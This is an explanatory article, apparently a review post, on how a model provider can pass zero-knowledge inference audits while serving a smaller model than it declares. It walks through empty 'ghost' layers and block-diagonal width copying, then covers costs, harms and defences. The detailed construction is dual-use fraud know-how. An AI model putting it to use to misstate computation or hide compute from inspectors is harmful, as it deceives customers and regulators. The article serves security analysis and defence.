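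Inactive parts of a model had already been used to attack federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a secure protocol shows the server only the sum of their updates. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the server sends different devices different versions of the model, some of which contain parameters that suppress a device's update. This weakens the privacy that the sum was meant to provide. Gong and colleagues know of no earlier work that built easy witnesses for proofs of transformer inference.

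### How a layer can leave its input unchanged

Adding layers to a transformer normally changes its output, because even a tiny change to the hidden state affects the next normalisation and everything after it. A proof requires an exact match, so the ghost layers have to add exactly zero to the hidden state.

Residual connections allow an added layer to pass its input through unchanged. Each half of a block computes x + F(LN(x)), where F is either the attention step or the feed-forward step. If F always returns zero, the half-block returns x. Gong and colleagues set all six matrices of an added layer, W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O, W_1 and W_2, to zero. In architectures that also add fixed numbers, called biases, after each matrix product, they set the added layer's biases to zero too.

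Take a model of width 2 with a single token, whose hidden state is x = (1, 3). The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the normalised state is (−1, 1). An added layer then computes:

```
query, key, value  =  (−1, 1) · 0           =  (0, 0)
attention output   =  1 · (0, 0) · 0        =  (0, 0)
after attention    =  (1, 3) + (0, 0)       =  (1, 3)

normalised again   =  (−1, 1)
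feed-forward list  =  GELU( (−1, 1) · 0 )   =  (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
feed-forward half  =  (0, …, 0) · 0         =  (0, 0)
after the layer    =  (1, 3) + (0, 0)       =  (1, 3)
```

Here a single 0 after a multiplication sign stands for a matrix of zeros. The layer returns the state (1, 3) unchanged, and a second added layer would do the same. Normalisation changes only the copy of the state that goes into F. The layer multiplies that copy by zero, so the values of γ and β make no difference.

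With more tokens, all the attention scores are 0 because every query and key is 0. The softmax therefore gives each token an equal weight, such as 1/3 when a token attends to three tokens. The values are also 0, so their weighted average is 0. Rotating the queries and keys to encode positions, as some architectures do, doesn't change this, since rotating (0, 0) gives (0, 0).

The construction depends on the order of operations. The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition, computing LN(x + F(x)). With F equal to zero and the same γ and β, such a layer would change its input, turning (1, 3) into (−1, 1). Most current language models normalise first, and Gong and colleagues apply the construction to those models.

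A layer that adds zero also leaves its input unchanged after the conversion to whole numbers, because zero stays zero when a program rescales and rounds it. In Solberg's arithmetic, for example, the residual addition alters a sum only if it falls outside the permitted range, from −2²³ to 2²³ − 1, so a state already inside that range is unchanged. The same is true in floating-point arithmetic.

### Extra units in a layer that works

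The provider can also make the working layers look larger. Each entry in the long list inside the feed-forward half is called a unit and has incoming weights in W_1 and outgoing weights in W_2.

Suppose a layer has two units and receives the normalised state (−1, 1). For simplicity, let φ be ReLU. The first unit has incoming weights 1 and 3 and gives −1 + 3 = 2. The second has incoming weights −1 and 4 and gives 1 + 4 = 5. If their outgoing weights are (3, 1) and (0, 2), the output is

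```
2·(3, 1) + 5·(0, 2)  =  (6, 12)
```

Now the provider declares four units and gives the two new ones only zero weights. The list becomes (2, 5, 0, 0), because ReLU turns 0 into 0, as do GELU and other common choices. The output is

```
2·(3, 1) + 5·(0, 2) + 0·(0, 0) + 0·(0, 0)  =  (6, 12)
```

as before. The hidden state itself still has two numbers, so the rest of the model doesn't have to change. Widening the hidden state is harder, because the extra numbers would alter its mean and standard deviation, and requires a different construction that copies the small model several times.

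### Why the audit passes for every prompt

Nothing in these calculations depended on the numbers 1 and 3. The added layers return any hidden state they receive, whatever the customer wrote.

In the example, the declared model starts from the same embedding matrix as the served one and has the same first six layers, so both reach the same hidden states after layer six. Layers seven to twelve pass those states on. Both models then apply the same final normalisation and output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same score. With the same random seed, they choose the same next token, append it to the same text and begin the next pass from the same input. The two models therefore agree on the whole reply:

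```
f_declared( W_ghost, x; s )  =  f_served( W_served, x; s )
```

for every prompt x and seed s that the served model supports. The main restriction is length, since the served model has to be able to handle the prompt. Gong and colleagues require this equality in general because a match on one prompt would be useless to the provider. It can't know which replies the auditor will pick, and it can't adjust the weights afterwards. Because the equality holds in general, every audit passes, however many replies the auditor picks.

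To produce the proof, the provider enters the served model's intermediate results for the first six layers. For the other layers, it enters zeros as the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps and copies the hidden state from one layer to the next. The record must still contain the empty layers' normalised states and softmax shares, because the circuit has equations for them. These values are all correct results of the declared calculation, so the lookups and sumchecks succeed without any tampering.

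Zero knowledge keeps the verifier from learning that an added layer's weights are all zeros. If a proof revealed the value of the layer's weight polynomial at a random point, the verifier would see 0 and could conclude that the weight matrix was almost certainly all zeros. Masking hides that value, so how a proof looks doesn't depend on whether the weights are zeros or trained values. Gong and colleagues therefore conclude that, for the same architecture, prompt and reply, nobody can tell proofs for a model with all-zero layers from proofs for an honest model.

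### How many weights the empty layers add

A layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so a layer of width 512 has about 3.1 million. The six working layers hold 18.9 million weights. Adding six empty layers of the same shape raises the declared number to 37.7 million, although no reply depends on the added half. Gong and colleagues tested the construction with these dimensions, and the model's perplexity did not change.

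Adding feed-forward units raises the weight count further. Doubling the units in each layer from 4d to 8d adds 8d² weights per layer, or 2.1 million at this width.

| Declared architecture | Weights in the layers | Weights that affect a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, the served model itself | 18.9 million | 18.9 million |
| 6 layers with twice as many feed-forward units | 31.5 million | 18.9 million |
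| 12 layers, 6 of them empty | 37.7 million | 18.9 million |
| 12 layers, 6 of them empty, all with twice as many units | 62.9 million | 18.9 million |

The table leaves out the embedding matrix, which the construction doesn't enlarge. The matrix matters in a model this small. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 512, it would hold 25.7 million weights. If the matrix is counted once, adding six empty layers would raise the total from 44.6 to 63.5 million weights, an increase of 42%. In large models, the layers hold nearly all the weights. Adding 32 empty layers to a 32-layer model with a width of 4,096 would raise the declared number of weights from 6.4 to 12.9 billion.

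The algebra works for any number of empty layers. The provider has committed to a value for every weight, including those in the empty layers, so the declared number of weights is correct as a count.

### How this differs from caching

Providers routinely avoid unnecessary computation, most commonly with a *KV cache*, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recalculate them for each new one. Writing 500 tokens after a 100-token prompt takes 500 passes. If every pass started from scratch, the model would process 174,750 token positions. With a cache it processes 599, and in exact arithmetic the reply is the same.

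A hollow model, like a cache, gives the same reply with less computation, so reduced computation alone doesn't distinguish fraud from good engineering. Gong and colleagues distinguish them by whether the provider runs the advertised model. A provider with a cache still does, and every layer still contributes to each new token. In their attack, the provider runs a different, smaller model, which they say "only mimics the outputs of the large model".

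Describing this as mimicking another large model is slightly misleading, because the committed twelve-layer model itself produces exactly these outputs. An honest programmer who inherited it would be right to skip the empty layers. The provider deceives earlier, by choosing weights that make half the layers useless and then advertising all twelve. A provider that had trained all twelve layers could not save work this way, because skipping six would change its replies and the proofs would fail.

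Leaving some weights out of a particular calculation isn't dishonest either. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Llama 4 Maverick, each token uses only a few experts, but other tokens use the rest. Meta publishes both the total number of weights and the number used per token.

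## How a proof can pass with a small model copied to fill a wider one

Empty layers make a model deeper but don't widen its hidden state, so a provider that wants to sell a model of width 512 as one of width 1,024 needs another method. In the second construction that Gong and colleagues describe, the declared model carries several identical copies of the small model's hidden state side by side. As before, the provider commits to the large model and answers customers with the small one.

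Width adds weights faster than depth does. Doubling the width quadruples the 12d² weights of each layer, here from 3.1 million to 12.6 million.

### Why extra width usually changes the output

The obvious way to widen a hidden state is to add zeros, but layer normalisation uses every entry. Adding two zeros to the state (1, 3) lowers its mean from 2 to 1 and raises its standard deviation from 1 to 1.22:

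```
LN(1, 3)        =  (−1, 1)
LN(1, 3, 0, 0)  =  (0, 1.63, −0.82, −0.82)
```

The first two entries are now wrong, and the added zeros are no longer zeros. Every later step would start from these numbers.

Researchers met this problem while trying to save on training by enlarging a small trained model instead of starting a large one from random weights. According to *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (2023), some of these methods only nearly preserve the small model's output, because of layer normalisation. That hardly matters for training. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) found in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* that an enlarged model can train well even if the enlargement spoils its output at first. A dishonest provider has no such leeway, because a single changed token makes an audit fail.

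### Copying the hidden state

Repeating a state's entries doesn't change their mean or standard deviation. Rx denotes m copies of the state x placed end to end. With m = 2 and x = (1, 3), Rx is (1, 3, 1, 3). Its mean is still 2 and its standard deviation 1, so normalisation gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is two copies of the normalised x, (−1, 1). The provider also has to copy the lists γ and β.

Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root of the mean square and doesn't subtract the mean. Repeating a vector doesn't change its mean square. For example, the mean square of (1, 3) is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and that of (1, 3, 1, 3) is (1 + 9 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. With both normalization methods, an input made of repeated copies therefore gives an output made of repeated copies.

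The provider now needs attention and feed-forward weights that do the same. If F is a half-block's calculation in the small model and F′ is its counterpart in the wide one, the requirement is the second line below:

```
LN(Rx)             =  R·LN(x)
F′( R·LN(x) )      =  R·F( LN(x) )
Rx + R·F( LN(x) )  =  R·( x + F( LN(x) ) )
```

The third line shows that the residual addition also preserves the copies. The provider first repeats the entries within each row of the embedding matrix, so a token with the row (1, 3) gets (1, 3, 1, 3). The state then has the form Rx after every layer.

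*Block-diagonal* matrices meet the requirement. They contain copies of a small matrix along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

```
W = | 1  1 |       W′ = | 1  1  0  0 |
    | 3  2 |            | 3  2  0  0 |
                        | 0  0  1  1 |
                        | 0  0  3  2 |

(−1, 1)·W          =  (2, 1)
(−1, 1, −1, 1)·W′  =  (2, 1, 2, 1)
```

The zeros keep the copies from mixing. The provider can build all six matrices of a layer this way and copy the biases if the architecture has any.

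In *Scaling Smart*, Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) used this kind of copying for a legitimate purpose, to give wider models a head start in training. In most of the layers they examined, the copied weights were identical at first and drifted apart during training. A hollow model is a small model widened by copying but never given this further training.

### Attention with more heads

Suppose W in the example is the query matrix W_Q of a model with a single attention head. The token's query is (2, 1). If an earlier token has the key (1, 2), their dot product is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, and dividing by the square root of the head size gives a score of 4/√2, or about 2.83.

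The wide model has two heads, each the same size as the original head. Each receives the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 2), so it calculates the same score as the small model. The softmax compares scores across tokens, and the number of tokens hasn't changed, so each head gives every token the same weight as the small model did. Both heads then output the same weighted average of the values, and a block-diagonal W_O turns these outputs into two copies of the small model's attention output.

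If the provider kept one head and doubled its size, every score would be too large by a factor of √2. For example, the query (2, 1, 2, 1) and the key (1, 2, 1, 2) have a product of 8, which gives a score of 8/√4 = 4. Samragh and colleagues show that dividing the query weights by √2 corrects this, but adding heads requires no correction. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), which uses their method to adapt models to new languages, also adds heads.

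A declared model with twice the width and heads of a smaller one doesn't look suspicious, because developers often scale their models this way. Samragh and colleagues started with a 24-layer model that had 350 million weights, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads. Doubling its width and number of heads gave it the shape of OPT-1.3B, a published Meta model with 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and 32 heads.

### The feed-forward half

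The two-unit feed-forward layer from the previous section turned the normalised state (−1, 1) into the list (2, 5) and then into the output (6, 12). With block-diagonal W_1 and W_2, the wide layer has four units. The function φ treats each entry separately, so equal entries stay equal:

```
list               =  (2, 5, 2, 5)
output             =  (6, 12, 6, 12)
after the layer    =  (1, 3, 1, 3) + (6, 12, 6, 12)  =  (7, 15, 7, 15)
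```

The small model would have reached (7, 15).

The matrices that Gong and colleagues print for W_O and W_2 don't work as written. Both produce an output as wide as the small model's state, which the model can't add to the wide state. Their W_2′ also adds up the m copies without dividing by m, so in this example it would give (12, 24) instead of (6, 12, 6, 12). The corrected forms are

```
W_O′ = blkdiag( W_O, …, W_O )
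W_2′ = blkdiag( W_2, …, W_2 )
```

where "blkdiag" stands for a block-diagonal matrix with m copies. The mistakes don't affect the conclusion. Perplexity stayed the same when the team widened a model from 512 to 1,024, so their program presumably used a form that works.

Other forms work too, including some without zeros. Because the copies of an input are equal, only the sum of the weights that multiply them matters. A weight of 6 can become 6 and 0, as in the block-diagonal form, but also 3 and 3, or 100 and −94. Samragh and colleagues fill all four blocks with W/2, and in one variant add random noise to one block and subtract it from its neighbour. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) splits the weights unequally so that the copies can learn different things in later training. A dishonest provider could use these methods to produce a matrix with no zeros and no visible repetition.

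For the six-layer model of width 512, doubling the width raises the number of weights in the layers from 18.9 million to 75.5 million. In the block-diagonal form, half of these are zeros and the rest are two copies of the original weights. The provider can also add empty layers to the widened model, since an empty layer passes on a copied state like any other. Six empty layers of the new width bring the total to 151 million, eight times the original number.

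### From the hidden state to the token scores

After the last layer, the wide model has m copies of the small model's final state but must produce one set of token scores. How the provider does this depends on whether the output matrix is separate from the embedding matrix.

If the output matrix is separate, the provider can place the small model's output matrix D above a block of zeros, so that the wide model uses only the first copy. It can also stack m copies of D/m, which averages the copies. Both give exactly the small model's scores.

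Many models instead use *tied* embeddings, meaning that one matrix serves for both purposes. A token's score is then the product of its embedding and the final state. Suppose the final state is (−1, 1) and the vocabulary has two tokens, with the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The scores are 0 and 2, and the softmax gives the second token a probability of 0.88. Copying doubles both lists, so each product has twice as many terms:

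```
(1, 1, 1, 1)   · (−1, 1, −1, 1)  =  0
(−1, 1, −1, 1) · (−1, 1, −1, 1)  =  4
```

The second token's probability rises to 0.98. Under greedy decoding the reply would stay the same, because doubling every score doesn't change which one is highest. But with random sampling, the wide model would choose the most likely tokens more often than the small model would, and some audits would fail.

Gong and colleagues fix this by multiplying the final state by 1/m. In this example, the state becomes (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and the scores return to 0 and 2. The architecture needs no extra step, since the provider can divide γ and β in the last normalisation by m. Wang and colleagues had already used the same fix for enlarged models.

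The scaling has to come at the very end. If the provider halved the state (1, 3) at the start, normalisation would cancel the halving in the input to the feed-forward part, which would still add (6, 12). The sum would be (6.5, 13.5), which isn't half of (7, 15).

### Widths that are not whole multiples

Plain copying can turn a width of 512 into 1,024 or 1,536, but not into 768. Wang and colleagues solve this by filling the remaining places with the average of the existing entries. At width 3, the state (1, 3) becomes (1, 3, 2). The mean is still 2, but the standard deviation falls to √(2/3), or 0.82, because the new entry doesn't differ from the mean:

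```
LN(1, 3, 2)                    =  (−1.22, 1.22, 0)
with γ multiplied by √(2/3)    =  (−1, 1, 0)
```

The rest of the layer receives the small model's normalised state followed by a zero. The weights that multiply the zero can have any value, so a layer can contain ordinary-looking random weights that never affect a reply.

Gong and colleagues don't use this method. It would let a dishonest provider choose from more widths, but it depends on the factor √(2/3), which whole-number arithmetic can only approximate.

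### What exact agreement demands under rounding

The calculations so far assume exact arithmetic, while the proof covers a model that rounds to whole numbers. Rounding does not change the zeros in an empty layer, but copying requires more care.

Block-diagonal matrices don't change the small model's results in whole-number arithmetic. Each output is a sum of the same products as in the small model plus some zeros, and the order of the additions doesn't affect the sum. The program's rounding and lookup tables also give equal outputs for equal inputs. In floating-point arithmetic, a wider matrix might change the order of the additions and so the sum. Gong and colleagues say that their constructions still work there if the served model and the circuit follow the same numerical rules.

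Normalisation can introduce a difference between the small model and its widened copy if the program rounds too early. Suppose it calculates a mean by multiplying the sum by 1/width, stored to three decimal places. For a width of 3 and a sum of 3,000, the result is 3,000 · 0.333 = 999. When the width and sum both double, the result is 6,000 · 0.167 = 1,002. A program that divides the exact sum by the width and rounds once gets 1,000 both times.

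The repair for tied embeddings has a similar problem. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which compares ways of converting models for these proofs, also converts the normalisation weights, and if an entry of γ is 193, half of it isn't a whole number. The provider can avoid the division by leaving γ and β unchanged for the first copy and setting them to zero for the others. The final state is then (−1, 1, 0, 0), and the tied embeddings give scores of exactly 0 and 2.

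Small differences like the one between 999 and 1,002 need not stop the provider either, because it writes the program that serves customers and can make it round the way the declared circuit does. As long as the copies in the declared model stay equal, the provider can calculate one and know the rest. The served model may then differ slightly from the original small model, but it will agree with the declared one, and the audit checks for that agreement.

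### Position encodings

A transformer also needs information about the order of the tokens. The declared architecture fixes how the model receives this information, and with some methods, a small model can't be copied to fill a wider one.

GPT-2 has a table of learned position vectors, one for each place in the text, and adds the matching one to each token's embedding. The table is part of the weights, so the provider can copy its entries the same way it copies those of the embedding matrix.

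Most recent models use *rotary* encodings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The angles also depend on the head size. With the usual settings, a head with four entries rotates its two pairs by t and t/100 radians at position t, while a head with eight entries uses t, t/10, t/100 and t/1,000. Because the copying construction adds heads without enlarging them, each copy has the same rotations as the original and the attention scores don't change.

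The original transformer of 2017 used fixed *sinusoidal* encodings, which it calculated from sines and cosines according to a public formula. The formula depends on the width. At position 1 it gives

```
width 2            (0.84, 0.54)
width 4            (0.84, 0.54, 0.01, 1.00)
two copies         (0.84, 0.54, 0.84, 0.54)
```

The construction needs the last line, but the circuit calculates the second. The provider can't change the numbers in the second line because they aren't weights, so the copies differ before the first layer, and the proof fails when the provider fills in copied states. Empty layers still work with this encoding because they don't change the width.

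Researchers who enlarge models for training can change the program. Samragh and colleagues, for instance, redefine the position step where necessary so that it repeats the small model's values. A dishonest provider could declare an architecture with the same change, but anyone who read the declaration would see that a model of width 1,024 calculates encodings for width 512 and repeats them.

Gong and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because many modern models don't use sinusoidal encodings. They don't rule out another construction that could widen models that do use them.

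### Designs the paper does not test

Gong and colleagues tested copying only on a small GPT-2-style model, with 64-token prompts and greedy decoding. They therefore support their claim about rotary encodings with algebra rather than experiments, and they didn't test several other features of current models.

Some of these features should cause little difficulty. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so the provider would copy each group as a whole. Gated feed-forward layers multiply two lists entry by entry, so duplicating both lists duplicates the result. For example, (2, 5) times (3, 1) gives (6, 5), and (2, 5, 2, 5) times (3, 1, 3, 1) gives (6, 5, 6, 5).

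Mixture-of-experts models are a larger gap. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* described them in September 2026 as widely deployed but unstudied in research on proofs for language models, though FlashProve has since covered them. Copying should work on them too. The router scores experts much as the output matrix scores tokens, so the provider could place the small router's weights above a block of zeros. Each token would then go to the same expert as before, and the provider could widen every expert with block-diagonal matrices.

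A provider could also declare more experts rather than wider ones. Suppose the router sends each token to a single expert and scales that expert's output only by the expert's own score. If the provider duplicates an expert along with its router weights, the two copies always receive the same score. The reply is the same whichever copy the router picks, so the provider never has to load the duplicate when it serves customers.

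## What the attack saves and when it would pay

A provider with a hollow model serves customers for what a small model costs to run, but it has to produce proofs for the large one it declared. Whether that is profitable depends on how many replies it has to prove and whether customers pay more for a larger declared model.

### The experiment

Gong and colleagues tested the attack with zkGPT's proving procedure on a 20-core desktop processor. In the test, the provider served a GPT-2-style transformer with six layers and a width of 512. The team declared this model in three larger forms: with six empty layers added, with the hidden state copied to a width of 1,024, and with both changes. For comparison, they also ran and proved an honest model with 12 layers and a width of 1,024. All prompts were 64 tokens long, and the models used greedy decoding. The team chose a small model because they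 wanted to produce complete proofs and to test whether the constructions work, not how fast a large service would run.

The table gives times as multiples of those for the small model served honestly. Gates are the operations in the circuit.

| What the provider does | Declared model | Reading the prompt | Generating | Gates | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the small model honestly | 6 layers, width 512 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× | 45.6 KB |
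| Adds empty layers | 12 layers, width 512 | 1× | 1× | 1.99× | 1.69× | 1.72× | 83.5 KB |
| Copies the hidden state | 6 layers, width 1,024 | 1× | 1× | 2.95× | 1.87× | 1.30× | 48.2 KB |
| Does both | 12 layers, width 1,024 | 1× | 1× | 5.89× | 4.81× | 2.48× | 88.3 KB |
| Serves the large model honestly | 12 layers, width 1,024 | 2.4× | 3.1× | 5.89× | 4.74× | 2.56× | 88.3 KB |

The provider runs the same six-layer model in the first four rows whatever it declares, so its serving time can't change and the 1× entries are not really a finding.

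The last two rows compare the combined attack with the honest large model. Both declare the same architecture and therefore use the same circuit, so their gate counts and proof sizes match exactly. The hollow model took 1.5% longer to prove, and its proofs took 3% less time to check. These small differences in opposite directions are probably variation between runs, although the paper doesn't report how much its timings varied.

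Gong and colleagues' own figures show that when a provider combines the two constructions, the increases in proving work multiply or grow even faster, although the paper says they add up. Doubling the depth gives 1.99 times as many gates and doubling the width gives 2.95 times as many. The product is 5.87, almost exactly what they measured when they doubled both, whereas adding the two increases would give only 3.94. Proving time grew by more than 3.16 times, the product of the separate factors for time. A provider that uses both constructions therefore has to do far more proving work per audit than the separate tests suggest.

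The honest large model took 3.1 times as long to generate text, although its layers hold eight times as many weights. Gong and colleagues estimate that it needs 4.5 times as much arithmetic for reading and 7.8 times as much for generating. The second figure seems to count only the layers, and including the output matrix for GPT-2's vocabulary would lower it to about 4.5. Gong and colleagues don't explain why the measured ratio is lower still, but when small models run on an ordinary processor, fixed tasks such as starting each operation take up much of the time. With large models, the saving in time would probably be closer to the saving in arithmetic.

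The abstract's claim of "zero quality loss" is true only relative to the small model, because all the hollow versions give the same replies as that model. The paper doesn't compare these replies with those of a properly trained 12-layer model or test whether a customer or an auditor could notice the difference.

### What the provider saves

The paper reports serving and proving times as separate ratios, so it doesn't show what a provider would save overall. The illustrative calculation below combines the serving ratio of 3.1 from this experiment with the proving overhead of 72 from FlashProve, a different system whose developers measured it on data-centre GPUs with a model thousands of times larger. zkGPT's own overhead would fit better, but the length of the text in its published test is uncertain. Solberg leaves zkGPT out of a comparison of proving times per token for the same reason.

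Let the cost of serving one reply with the small model be 1. Serving it with the large model then costs 3.1, and a proof for the large declared model costs 72 · 3.1 = 223.2, whether or not the model is hollow. If auditors demand proofs for a share a of the replies, the average costs per reply are

```
hollow provider          1    +  223.2·a
honest large provider    3.1  +  223.2·a
honest small provider    1    +   72·a
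```

| Audit rate | Hollow provider | Honest large provider | Saving from the attack | Honest small provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.10 | 68% | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 1.22 | 3.32 | 63% | 1.07 |
| 1% | 3.23 | 5.33 | 39% | 1.72 |
| 10% | 23.3 | 25.4 | 8.3% | 8.20 |
| 100% | 224.2 | 226.3 | 0.9% | 73.0 |

At an audit rate of 1%, the hollow provider spends 39% less than an honest provider of the large model. If it has to prove every reply, it saves only 0.9%. It saves 2.1 per reply in every row, but this becomes a smaller share of total spending as the cost of proving grows.

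If every reply were audited, even the small difference in proving time from the experiment could make the attack unprofitable. If proving a hollow model really took 1.5% longer, the extra time would cost the provider about 3.3 per reply, more than the 2.1 the attack saves.

More audits make the attack less attractive only by raising the provider's costs, because a hollow provider passes every audit. An auditor who raises the audit rate from 1% to 10% learns nothing new about the weights, but an honest large provider then pays almost five times as much.

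At an audit rate of 1%, the saving changes moderately with the serving ratio. It falls to 34% for requests that consist almost entirely of reading, where the ratio is 2.4, and rises to 51% at the theoretical ratio of 7.8.

The proving overhead can matter more. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at a factor of 71 to 93, so the hollow provider would save 40% to 35%. But Xia and colleagues cite proofs of fine-tuning that take about a thousand times as long as the training step. If proofs of replies had the same overhead, the provider would save only 6%.

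Cheaper proofs therefore make the attack relatively more profitable. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that, like FlashProve-Next, proves only a sample of the computation. If such a method cut the cost of a proof to a tenth, a hollow provider would still save 8.3%, even with every reply audited.

The illustration also assumes that the provider pays for the proofs. If auditors or customers pay instead, the provider saves 68% of its serving costs at any audit rate.

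A hollow provider might also cut its proving costs by writing its own prover. That prover could skip multiplications by zero weights, though not all the work for the empty layers. In the extreme case, proving the hollow model would cost no more than proving the small one. The hollow provider would then spend the same as the honest small provider in every row, and 68% less than the honest large provider even if it had to prove every reply.

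The largest saving may be in training, which the illustration leaves out. Training a model with eight times as many weights on the same text takes roughly eight times as much computation, and the hollow provider trains only the small model.

### Why the attack needs a price premium

A company that owns only a small model could also sell it honestly as a small model, and its proofs would then cover a smaller circuit. At an audit rate of 1%, it would spend 1.72 per reply. Declaring the larger size raises that by 88%, to 3.23.

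The attack therefore pays only if declaring the larger size raises the price by more than 1.51 per reply. If competition keeps prices close to costs, the large model sells for 3.61 more than the small one (5.33 minus 1.72), and the hollow provider keeps 2.10 of the difference. If customers pay the same for both, the hollow provider earns 1.51 less per reply than it would by selling the small model honestly.

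When every reply is audited, the hollow provider needs almost the whole price difference to break even. The honest providers' costs differ by 153.3, and declaring the larger size costs the hollow provider 151.2. A small customer discount would be enough to turn its profit into a loss.

These figures assume that the cost of proving rises in proportion to the cost of serving. In the experiment, the cost of proving rose faster, by a factor of 4.74 instead of 3.1. If the same were true here, an honest small provider would pay only 47 per proof, and the premium would have to exceed 1.76 at an audit rate of 1%.

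The attack suits a provider that has no large model and wants to appear to have one. It is of little use to a company that already has a good large model and wants to run it more cheaply, since emptying trained layers would ruin the replies. Song lists seven kinds of cheating that are common when a provider holds the full weights, including quantisation, skipped layers and truncated prompts. The list does not include hollow models.

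### Whether customers pay for size

The programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but published a reservation with it, calling the motivation for inflating the declared size "weak". It noted that in many settings users judge a model by the quality of its output, not by its number of weights. A provider that declares a much larger model than it serves risks someone noticing that the replies are too poor for a model of that size, while one that declares a slightly larger model may gain too little to make the fraud worthwhile. The committee also found that the paper lacked a detailed discussion of realistic incentives and savings.

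Gong and colleagues concede that an extreme overstatement could be detected. They consider a modest one the realistic case, because it leaves weaker evidence and because small savings add up for a service with many customers.

They give no figures, but a simple example supports their point about scale. Suppose a provider has a 32-layer model and declares 40 layers, eight of them empty. If serving costs are proportional to the number of layers, the provider saves a fifth of what an honest 40-layer model would cost to run. At an honest serving cost of one cent per reply and a million replies a day, it saves $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. With FlashProve's overhead and an audit rate of 1%, an honest provider would pay 1.72 cents per reply including proofs, so the dishonest provider would save about 12% of the total.

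A provider would probably use empty layers for such a modest overstatement, because plain copying at least quadruples the weights in the layers. In the experiment, the declared model has eight times as many weights as the one used, which is well outside the range Gong and colleagues consider realistic.

This argument addresses the dilemma about the size of the gap but not the objection that users buy quality. The $730,000 saving is relative to running a 40-layer model honestly. A provider that openly sold a 32-layer model would have the same serving costs and cheaper proofs. A provider therefore gains from the false claim only if customers pay more for 40 layers than for 32 when the replies are equally good.

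Gong and colleagues offer some evidence that a model's size influences customers. Companies prominently advertise the number of weights when they release models, and according to earlier research cited in the paper, users associate larger models and longer answers with greater accuracy. This evidence is about what people trust, not how much they pay. Gong and colleagues also say that many pricing schemes depend on declared size, but they name none.

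Some companies that host open models set prices by the number of weights, but those weights are public, so the attack fails. Companies with secret weights often keep the size secret too, so they have no declared size to inflate. Song's design supports this secrecy because its proofs are meant to hide the model's depth and width and reveal only upper limits on its size.

The attack therefore needs an unusual seller, one that publishes its model's architecture, keeps the weights secret and charges more for larger models. Such sellers may become more common if proofs of inference do. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a start-up called Attestable launched a service with such proofs in August 2026, but the speed it published is for Gemma 4, an open model whose weights are not secret.

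Customers may still have a sensible reason to pay for size, because quality is hard to test. A buyer can run a benchmark on school mathematics but can't easily measure how a model handles rare diseases or unusual legal questions. If larger models from honest companies tend to do better on such questions, buyers can infer something from the declared size that they can't learn from the benchmark. A hollow provider can exploit that inference by matching the benchmark scores of a weak 40-layer model and charging for the broader knowledge that buyers expect from 40 layers.

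### Who is harmed

A customer who pays extra for a larger model loses the premium and may also rely on abilities that the model doesn't have. But a customer who chose the model based on careful tests, at a price that suits its quality, may lose nothing. Although the provider lied about how the model works, the replies are exactly as good as the ones the customer tested.

The harm is clearer if the contract pays for computation. Suppose a network rewards its members for the number of multiplications their declared architectures require. A member running the hollow model from the experiment could claim 7.8 times as much work as it did, by the paper's estimate for generated text. The quality of the replies doesn't matter here, because the buyer is paying for the computation.

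The attack can also hurt honest competitors. In the illustration with a 1% audit rate, a hollow provider could charge 4.50 per reply and make a profit, while an honest provider of the large model would have to charge at least 5.33. The honest provider's better replies would protect it only if customers could recognise them. Companies that truthfully sell small models would lose customers to a rival whose model is no better but looks larger.

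For regulators, the danger is that a provider could use overstated computation to hide other work. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes proposals for an international pause on training in which inspectors would check that monitored chips only run permitted models. Suppose a data centre reports that serving its declared model keeps 1,000 chips busy. If that model is hollow and the ratio of 3.1 applies, 323 chips are enough to serve the same replies. The other 677 could train an undeclared model, while every proof of a reply passed. (This leaves out the chips that produce the proofs.)

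The committee's objection is weak in this case because the operator gains hidden computing capacity even if no customer cares about the model's size. But an inspector would be misled only if they used the declared architecture to estimate how busy the chips are. Lui notes that proofs or repeated calculations would have to be combined with measures to account for undeclared computation.

Rules that impose extra duties on larger models create the opposite incentive. A company that wants to avoid those duties has to make its model look smaller, and ghost weights can only make it look larger.

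## Ways to close or narrow the gap

People who check a proof may want to know which model wrote the reply, how good that model is, or how much computation the provider did, and each of these needs a different defence. For example, a regulator who wants to know how busy a data centre's chips are can learn little from a benchmark score, and a customer who only wants good answers has no reason to measure the computation.

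### Tying the commitment to known weights

The surest defence against hollow weights is to let outsiders inspect them. In a reference-bound deployment, someone outside the company knows the weights, so the provider can't hide empty layers. A developer could still publish a hollow model, but anyone who downloaded it could see that half of its layers contain only zeros.

If the weights are public, the customer may not need a zero-knowledge proof of each reply. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method in which two servers answer a query that neither can read. The customer checks the result with data that the model's owner posts alongside the weights. Both the privacy and the check depend on the two servers not colluding. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the customer's device needs 179 megabytes of storage, compared with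 140 gigabytes to run the model locally. The servers do no more computation than they would for ordinary inference.

If the weights are secret, the inspector who vouches for the commitment can also examine the model. One simple test is to leave out each layer in turn and see whether the token scores change, since leaving out an empty layer changes nothing. To find a copied hidden state, the inspector can check whether the state repeats itself while the model runs, as (1, 3, 1, 3) does. These tests can't rule out every shortcut, but the inspector can also measure the model's quality directly. However, the provider has to trust the inspector with the weights, its most valuable secret.

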